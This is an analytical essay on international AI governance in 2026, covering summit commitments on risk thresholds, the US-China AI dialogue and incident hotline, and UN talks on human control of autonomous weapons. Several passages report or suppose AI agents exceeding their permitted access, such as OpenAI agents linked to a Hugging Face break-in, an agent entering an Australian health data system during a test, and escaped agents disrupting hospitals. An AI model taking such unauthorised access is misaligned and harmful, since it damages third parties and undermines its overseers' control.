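In November, President Macron of France gathered governments and seven companies in support of the Paris Call for AI Safety. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and that developers promised mechanisms for interrupting their models. Independent evaluations are meant to cover malicious use and "loss of control", but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*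 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), whose director was one of the lead organisers of the red lines campaign.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks. The summit's declaration mainly sought investment in AI for poorer countries. If governments took the full year, they would finish about eleven months after the red lines campaign's deadline, and the framework might still contain no prohibitions.

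### Why governments produced no thresholds

One explanation is that vague terms concealed a disagreement that emerged when governments had to choose numbers. If so, one government probably proposed a threshold and another rejected it. The published summit texts contain no evidence of such an exchange, though it could have taken place in private.

A dispute between the United States and China cannot explain the missing thresholds, because China never joined the plan to develop them. Such a dispute might at most explain why China stayed out at Seoul, but then the disagreement emerged when the text first became specific, which is earlier than the explanation requires. The governments that failed to develop the thresholds were the United States, its allies and other countries that had accepted the Seoul wording.

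*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found experts divided on how to set thresholds and on what role limits on training compute should play. Such limits are easy to measure, but developers can get around them and they quickly go out of date. The experts largely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, but not on what companies should do after breaching a threshold. The survey appeared six months after the Paris summit and polled experts rather than governments. It suggests that nobody knew how to set a good threshold, a simpler obstacle than concealed disagreement and one that even governments with identical aims would have faced.

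The other explanation is that governments lost interest. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, so neither went to Paris under the leaders who had promised to work on thresholds. France, as host, focused the agenda on access, energy and employment. If the Seoul governments had tried to agree and failed, they could have written that work on thresholds would continue, as diplomats often do when talks stall. Their silence suggests that few were still trying, but it isn't proof, because governments may also prefer not to advertise a failure.

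I would put more weight on changed priorities, at least for Paris.

The governments' promise to write proposals was so vague that they could drop it without saying so. Even a clear definition of "severe" would not have helped much while nobody was responsible for writing the proposals. The companies' commitments were easier to check, because anyone could see on the date of the summit whether a company had published its thresholds.

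In September and October 2026, French ministers tried to set up a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) reports, citing Politico Europe, that the United States would not join the other six members in a statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment. An anonymous White House official called the proposal vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The vague wording gave the United States a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse, but a more precise proposal might have fared no better, since Washington also wanted to follow its own approach.

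The Finnish and Norwegian call is a better test of the two explanations. If governments had not set thresholds only because they had lost interest, renewed interest should eventually produce some. The 22 leaders have asked for an institution that would act on thresholds, and none of the thresholds exists yet, but the call is only two months old. If its supporters start work and then disagree over the numbers, the case for a concealed disagreement will be much stronger.

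### What the early texts did produce

The summits had more success in creating institutions. A British minister said in a statement on the UK Parliament website that the United Kingdom had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The United States, Japan and Singapore followed. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records an agreement at Seoul among the leaders of ten countries and the European Union to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The same governments had backed safety testing at Bletchley, also without China.

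The institutes could have been created without vague wording about catastrophe. Britain could set up its own institute without any other government's consent, and the agreements on testing and safety science came from a small group with similar views. The Bletchley summit may have helped by giving ministers a reason to announce something, but a summit with a plainer declaration could have done that too.

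The same British minister listed the shared scientific report, now the International AI Safety Report, among the results of Bletchley, but the role of the vague wording is harder to judge here. A report for governments that disagree about AI is more useful if many of them support it, and the undefined terms let them commission an inquiry into catastrophic risks without first conceding how likely or serious those risks were. The vague wording was probably useful, but there is little reason to think it was necessary, since a declaration that simply asked scientists to study the dangers of frontier AI might have attracted the same support.

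The Seoul ministers set the Paris summit as the deadline for both the report and the thresholds. Bengio's team published its report in January 2025, days before the summit. The team had a chair and a clear task, and it could describe experts' disagreements in the report without resolving them, while ministers would have had to settle their own differences to agree on a common threshold.

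## How the United States and China describe the same agreement

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme on Chinese state television. The two governments published separate readouts with nearly identical wording on nuclear weapons, so nobody disputed what the leaders had said.

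The meaning of their promise is less clear. Suppose an early-warning system that uses AI reports incoming missiles, recommends a counterattack and gives a president six minutes to respond. The president has no time to check the data and approves. A person made the decision, so the government could claim to have kept its promise, but a critic could reply that the software had left the president nothing to decide. Or suppose a government orders a system in advance to fire if an attack kills the country's leaders. People made that decision too, but possibly years before anyone knew the circumstances.

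The Lima wording rules out one case, in which a computer orders a nuclear strike that no person has approved. Neither government is likely to want such a system, so the promise was easy to make. The leaders did not address AI that selects targets or sorts the intelligence that reaches a president. The standard for other military AI, "prudent and responsible", does not exclude any particular use.

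Officials from both countries had met in Geneva six months before Lima to discuss AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). No second round followed for two years, as the newsletter aisafetychina noted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

In May 2026, President Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments again agreed to talk about AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. A Chinese spokesman said only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a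 dialogue might produce such a protocol. But the spokesman did not give the dialogue's purpose, so China had not publicly accepted that terrorists and criminals were the main subject.

### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own statement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

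| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Topic | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
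| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two passages are almost the same apart from the name. Two press offices working separately are unlikely to have both written "exchange views on risks and benefits related to", so the negotiators probably agreed on a common sentence and let each government fill in its own term. The Chinese officials published second, so they could instead have copied the American wording. Either way, these two texts are closer to an agreed document than most pairs of readouts.

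The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. He wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint.

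When reporters asked about the American term, China's foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese original, in Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), uses 提法 ("way of putting things") for "wording". The spokesperson still said 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") throughout the reply.

An American official can read "respects" as acceptance, while a Chinese official can read it as politeness about the other side's choice of words. The spokesperson added that the parties could talk further and "seek consensus" as the technology develops. If the spokesperson meant consensus on the name, the leaders had not fully agreed on it, contrary to the White House's account. But the spokesperson could equally have meant consensus on AI policy in general.

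### Whether the two names cover the same technology

AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a theoretical system that surpasses people in every intellectual field. If the White House meant this, the two governments had agreed to very different things. Under China's description, the channel would cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a bank, while under the American one it would not be used until somebody built a superintelligence.

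The timing suggests that the White House changed only the label. On 21 September, three days before the leaders met, Bessent said the planned talks were "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he preferred the term "super intelligence", and by the end of the week the fact sheet used it. Nobody reported that the negotiators reopened the scope of the talks in those four days.

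Trump then signed an executive order on 29 September that requires federal agencies to use the new term. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute. The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set, which includes a service that recommends films. So for American officials, "SI" currently covers at least as much as most people mean by "AI".

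This may not last. The order's definition also covers much simpler systems, but its opening section justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The deadline is 28 November 2026.

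Suppose Congress then limited "super intelligence" to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a smaller American medical model shut down a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials would see an AI incident, but American officials could deny that it was an SI incident. The United States would have narrowed its side of the arrangement without negotiating with China. For now only the labels differ, and Trump can promote his term without Xi having to adopt it.

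### Human control and human involvement in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times (2026). He had used much the same words at the White House in September.

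The next day, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's major achievements. Xinhua's account, as reported by Global Times, does not mention military decisions.

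Xi's principle applies to all AI. If a civilian agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and nobody could stop it, that would violate the principle but not the agreement Bessent described. Bessent's version is narrower in scope and would be much more useful to a military planner, because it identifies a kind of decision that a machine should not make alone.

The two men also described different roles for people. An officer can be involved in a decision just by pressing a button when the software prompts them to, without really controlling the system. The CCTV programme describes a case, first reported by CNN, in which an American analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. People were involved throughout, but the forces would still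 have boarded the ship in error if the officer had not checked.

Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said people must be involved before anyone launches a "major military operation". The first wording would require human approval for every burst from an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The other two might not, because a single burst is unlikely to count as major. He did not explain what "major" meant. A diplomat would normally expect an agreed text to use one of these versions.

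Chinese officials attributed the sentence on human control to Xi alone, as something the two countries *should* do, while Bessent said both presidents had agreed. Official Chinese accounts often focus on what Xi said, so their omission of an agreement on military AI does not show that he rejected it. Bessent may have been reporting a real exchange that China preferred not to publicise, or he may have turned Xi's general remark into a specific commitment.

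The United States had "yet to publish its own account" when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The main American evidence was therefore Bessent's interview and some remarks by Trump. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on the technology. When asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (張, 2026).

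If Xi did agree to what Bessent described, the two countries have extended their Lima promise from nuclear weapons to every major military operation. Both governments' readouts include the Lima promise, but China has not publicly confirmed the newer one. If a Chinese drone swarm chose its own targets next year, American officials could cite a television interview to argue that China had broken its promise, and Chinese officials could say they had never made it.

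### How a warning would reach the other government

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying in November that the two countries were creating a direct way for either to "swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its SI models". An official would have to interpret almost every word of that phrase before acting on it. For example, if an agent escaped from an American company's test and disrupted the computers of a hospital in Guangdong, officials would have to decide whether the incident was "serious".

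The company first has to notice the hospital's trouble and connect it with its own agent. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to find that its agents were probably responsible. The term "involving" is undefined, so if the agent found a weakness in the hospital's software and a human criminal used it a week later, the company could argue that its model was not involved in the attack. The hospital might also notice before the company does, and the first message would then be a question from China rather than a warning from the United States.

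The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Under California's law, most reports go to the state, not the federal government. The law might not apply if the hospital only had to postpone appointments, because its loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or injury. The two countries would therefore have to define "serious" in their rules for companies before they could agree on which incidents to report to each other.

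Next, officials have to decide whether the event counts as an "incident" for the channel. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. They were giving a reporter examples, not proposing treaty definitions, but applying those examples would give different answers about which events qualify.

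| Event | Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in a test enters private pages of a Chinese government site and damages nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent in a test accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals direct an AI model to shut down the hospital | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
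| A spy copies an American model and has not yet used it | No | No | Probably not |

Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an incident, and mentioned a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possibilities. Even a stolen model could plausibly prompt a warning. The victim might want to tell the other country that a dangerous model had been stolen, unless it suspected that country of the theft.

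Triolo's trigger could also be too broad. Read literally, it includes an American AI agent that breaks into an American company, because the access would occur in one of the two countries. The United States would then have to tell China about its own firms' security failures, even when nothing in China was at risk.

The word "its" causes a separate problem. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. If an American company ran a modified Chinese model in Malaysia and the model attacked a bank in Shanghai, "its" could refer to the country where the model was developed or the country of the company running it. Each government could reasonably expect the other to call.

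Officials might also be unsure which line to use. In September the two countries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the agent had disrupted a military hospital, or a military AI system had caused the trouble, officials would have had to choose between the AI channel and the military one.

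Once a government decides to call the other, it needs a specific deadline in place of "swiftly." A deadline of an hour would help Chinese engineers contain an agent that was still spreading, but American officials would know very little by then. After three days, they could explain what had happened, but the warning might no longer be useful. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Officials could quickly send a message that said only "one of our agents may be on your networks," but the other side would find it hard to act on.

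Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. Triolo suggested using technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. These channels would serve different purposes, because finding the agent would take engineers who could read the logs, while a promise that the United States had no hostile intentions would have to come from a president.

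Officials and observers have disagreed about whether the line is open. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said on the CCTV programme of early October that he understood it was already operating. More than a month later, Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Rudd and Bessent may have meant different things, since governments can exchange telephone numbers long before they agree on procedures.

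The reply is the least developed step, because neither government has publicly described what the recipient of a warning should do. Chinese officials who received one might disconnect the hospital, ask for the agent's logs, complain in public or retaliate. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". A state that had planned an attack could also call it an accident, so the caller would have to supply evidence as well as an assurance.

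The best evidence might be the agent's instructions and records of its reasoning, which a company would consider trade secrets and a government might consider intelligence. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Trump said after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up", because he believed the United States was well ahead. An American official could therefore find it easier to send a warning than the evidence that would make it credible.

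Chinese and American accounts of even a public incident can differ. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered part of an Australian government health data system. CCTV called this the world's first autonomous AI intrusion into a government system and said the agent took internal files and tried to write to a server. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The two accounts do not clearly contradict each other, but a foreign ministry would react more strongly to the first than to the second.

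Much of this matters less if the channel is voluntary. Bessent's remarks, as reported, described what either side would be *able* to tell the other, and neither government has publicly accepted a duty to call. An official who wants to send a warning can do so without knowing exactly what "incident" means. But the other side learns nothing from silence, because a government that did not call might have had no incident, judged its incident too minor, or preferred to keep it secret.

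### Unfinished work or deliberate vagueness

The simplest explanation for these gaps is that officials have had little time. Less than two months passed between the summits in Washington and Shenzhen, and the domestic reporting rules that Triolo considers necessary take much longer to write. Officials would find it difficult to set a threshold for telling China about events that American companies do not yet have to report to Washington. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the realistic short-term goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

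According to CCTV, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their Cold War hotline agreement in June 1963 and were using the line by August. It connected leaders who could decide for themselves when to write, so its designers did not need to define an incident. The new channel could begin the same way, with named officials and no threshold for using it. If the governments took many months to appoint anyone, technical difficulty would be a poor explanation for the delay.

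There is good evidence that the ambiguity over the dialogue's name is deliberate. The two governments published nearly identical sentences one day apart but used different names, and the Chinese foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected the American name in its reply. Both sides knew about the difference and left it unresolved, though little depends on it so far.

The evidence about "incident" suggests unfinished work rather than deliberate ambiguity. The Rambouillet record includes rejected drafts and two readings that the parties announced at the time. Neither the United States nor China has published a reading of "incident" or accused the other of rejecting one. The analysts' disagreements show only what the governments could dispute. Trump's remark that he and Xi had not discussed definitions is also consistent with unfinished work, although a leader trying to avoid an argument could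 have said the same.

The disagreement over military AI is harder to classify. Governments had spent years arguing about human control in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, so neither side could have thought that "control" and "involved" were interchangeable. But there may be no shared text, only two officials' descriptions of a conversation. Until the United States publishes an account or China comments on Bessent's claim, careless or selective reporting is at least as likely an explanation as a deliberately ambiguous agreement.

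Politics also limits what the two governments can agree on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. On this view, more time would not help much, because they are competing for the technology they are supposed to discuss. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

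Whether the two governments held the promised November exchange also depends on what they count as an exchange. The day before the Shenzhen summit began on 18 November, they had not announced a separate date for it, and The Korea Times had already taken the promised exchange to mean the presidents' meeting. The governments kept the promise if the conversation in Shenzhen counts, but if the promise required a meeting of AI specialists, there is no public sign that one took place. According to Bloomberg, the Chinese readout said that both sides would cooperate more closely on AI.

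Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reports on the preparations concern tariffs, chip controls and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, and neither government has said that the incident channel is on the agenda. The two presidents could still announce who will answer a warning and how quickly, since neither decision would require them to define AI or reveal how a model works. If they do neither, the view that officials only need more time will be less convincing.

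## What "human control" became in the autonomous weapons talks

A lethal autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. One example is a drone that circles over a battlefield until its sensors pick up a radar station, then dives onto it. The person who launches such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

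Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Much of the argument has been about what people must still do when a machine selects the target.

### Meaningful control or appropriate judgement

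Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two ideas that few people would dispute: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The word "meaningful" rules out the second case but leaves open how much understanding is enough.

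That openness suited a broad coalition. A government that wanted to ban autonomous weapons could take the phrase to require human approval of every attack, and one that already owned automatic air defences could take it to require only that an officer set the limits and watch the screen. Campaigners also had a legal reason to use the phrase. *Box V* (2026), a statement to the talks by the coalition Stop Killer Robots, links responsibility and accountability to meaningful human control. If a drone destroys an ambulance, a court needs to find somebody who could have foreseen and prevented the attack.

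The United States already had its own phrase in Defense Department Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, which requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the talks, the United States argued that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon, and that less involvement is sometimes better. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has only seconds to fire, so requiring a sailor to approve each shot would make it useless.

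Human judgement can be present without human control, and vice versa. Suppose a commander studies a valley, concludes that only enemy tanks are there, and launches a drone that nobody can recall for six hours. The commander has exercised judgement but has no control if a school bus enters the valley in the fifth hour. An operator who can cancel any attack but sees only a flashing dot and a countdown has control but nothing to base a judgement on. The American phrase fits the first case better, and campaigners would object to both cases.

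### China's ban on "unacceptable" weapons

China has supported a ban since 2018, but only on a very small class of autonomous weapons, and at first only on their use, not their development. In a 2022 working paper, it divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and listed five features of the unacceptable ones. On the usual interpretation, a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. This table applies them to three hypothetical drones.

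| Feature | Drone A: its operator can recall it | Drone B: nobody can recall it, and it attacks only tanks | Drone C: nobody can recall it, it attacks anything, and it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No | Yes |
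| Learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No | No | Yes |
| "Unacceptable" to China | No | No | Yes |

The ban would cover only drone C, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Few commanders would want a weapon that might attack their own troops, so the ban would restrict China's armed forces very little. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by adding a recall button or freezing the weapon's software.

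Drone B is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's paper. Acceptable weapons must always stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time, but nobody can suspend drone B. It falls outside the unacceptable category because it attacks only tanks and doesn't learn.

### From the guiding principles to the rolling text

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which refer to "human-machine interaction" rather than "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An engineer who tested the targeting software three years before a war has interacted with the machine, so the phrase excluded almost nothing that any government was doing. The principles did establish that people remain responsible for the use of weapons because accountability cannot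 pass to machines, and later drafts include that idea too.

In 2023, members gave the experts a new task: to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). This left open whether governments were preparing a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a draft, which he called the rolling text, and revised it after each round of talks.

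The November 2024 version prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase was a compromise that combined the campaigners' "control" with the Americans' "judgement", though "context-appropriate" was much closer to the American "appropriate" than to "meaningful". Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

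The December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), no longer contains the prohibition. In the new wording, such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. Under the 2024 wording, an army that used a weapon without enough control would have broken the rule whatever the weapon hit. The later wording makes control a means of obeying other laws, so an army whose weapon hit only lawful targets could argue that it had evidently had enough control.

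The chair also moved the phrase from a section on existing law to one on duties specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. This could have suggested that control was a new duty, though the text uses "should" for the measures that follow.

Those measures are the most precise part of the draft. Under them, states should limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks it can make on its own. A person should assess the legal obligations. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and it should have a means of timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. An officer could check most of this before a launch. If the orders allow drone B two hours, ten square kilometres and four attacks, and the drone destroys itself afterwards, it could meet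 the requirements on time, area, number of attacks and deactivation even though nobody can recall it. Anyone who thinks control means being able to stop an attack would find that unsatisfactory.

### The last week of the experts' talks

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked them to preserve the detailed measures in the July draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The rule would exclude objects that are lawful targets only because of how they are being used. A civilian bus, for example, can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but a machine might still attack it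 in the afternoon, when it is carrying schoolchildren.

On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft and explained his changes in unusual detail. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, shows that he removed one paragraph because of a problem with the choice between "shall" and "should". The December version said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but the chair thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

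He also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", because "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". "Material" is hardly more exact. California, for example, uses the phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. He sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening.

| Wording | What happened to it | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that operate without context-appropriate control | Absent by December 2025 | Not public |
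| "Shall refrain" from manufacturing unlawful autonomous weapons | The chair removed it on 3 September | Some delegations opposed "shall"; Austria and Brazil regretted the loss |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Absent from the final report | Some delegations said these were not agreed terms in the law of war; the ICRC had wanted to keep them |
| Ethical considerations | Absent from the final report | Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text |
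| Definition by what a weapon "is capable of" doing | Kept | Some proposals would have defined it by purpose or main function |
| Human control and judgement | Kept as a requirement for obeying the law | Turkey and Russia accepted it on narrow readings |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States, adds that the final version removed references to design and development and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war alone. The narrower scope matters if police forces buy the weapons, because human rights law allows lethal force in far fewer situations than the law of war does.

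The negotiations weakened the definition less. Before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition. A drone designed to ask an operator before every attack would therefore still fall within the definition if it had a mode in which it could attack without asking.

Turkey, a large exporter of military drones, then recorded its own understanding of the human role. Its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN transcript. The chair used the same phrase when he presented the report a week later. In that word order, "human" may describe only "judgment", so a government could argue that software may do the controlling once a person has exercised judgement. Human Rights Watch describes the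 requirement as "human control and judgment", which rules out that argument. Neither version includes "meaningful", and campaigners had noticed by then. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists a side event during the session whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

At the same preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called human control an important element of compliance with the law, but said the "specific forms and methods" should be left to each state, according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

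These statements are much better evidence of constructive ambiguity than anything in the Bletchley record. Negotiators had spent years proposing and rejecting alternatives, and Turkey announced its reading of the words hours before the group adopted the report, so the other delegations knew of that reading when they agreed to the text.

### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia alone.

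The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, reports that delegates spent hours of the last night on a few words, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. One disputed word was "negotiate", which the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, speaking in English of "elaboration" and "elaborate".

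The experts now have two years to elaborate an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Brazil can call this negotiation because governments are drafting an instrument together, while Russia can say it has agreed only to more expert work. The difference may have little effect on the daily work in Geneva, but it will matter in 2028, when members will again need consensus to make the result binding.

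Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The resolution called for governments to negotiate "an instrument". That phrase doesn't commit them to a treaty, so probably fewer than 163 states support a binding instrument.

### Whether the vague term helped

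Defenders of the vague wording can point to the states that still take part in the talks. Russia told the September meeting that the CCW was the best place for the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. China welcomed the experts' report, and the United States did not block it. The report's definition depends on what a weapon can do, so it appears to cover drones A and B, which China's list of five features excluded.

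The movement is smaller than it seems. The definition describes the weapons but does not ban them, and Turkey's delegate noted that it leaves future understandings open. Russia told the same meeting that its position on regulation "remains unchanged" and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The major powers also had a strong reason to stay whatever the wording, since only members can use a veto.

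Other states' positions changed more, and by September Human Rights Watch counted a record 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership. The compromise wording may have helped bring the 76 states together, but they include neither Russia nor the United States.

Critics point out that more than ten years of talks have produced no binding rule while armies acquired the weapons, but this doesn't show that the vague term was to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, mainly blames states that used the consensus rule to block progress. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* makes the same complaint and adds that states already share much common ground on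 meaningful human control. The United States and Russia openly opposed new binding rules, so they did not need a vague term to hide their objection. If the chair had proposed a strict definition in 2014, one of them would almost certainly have blocked it.

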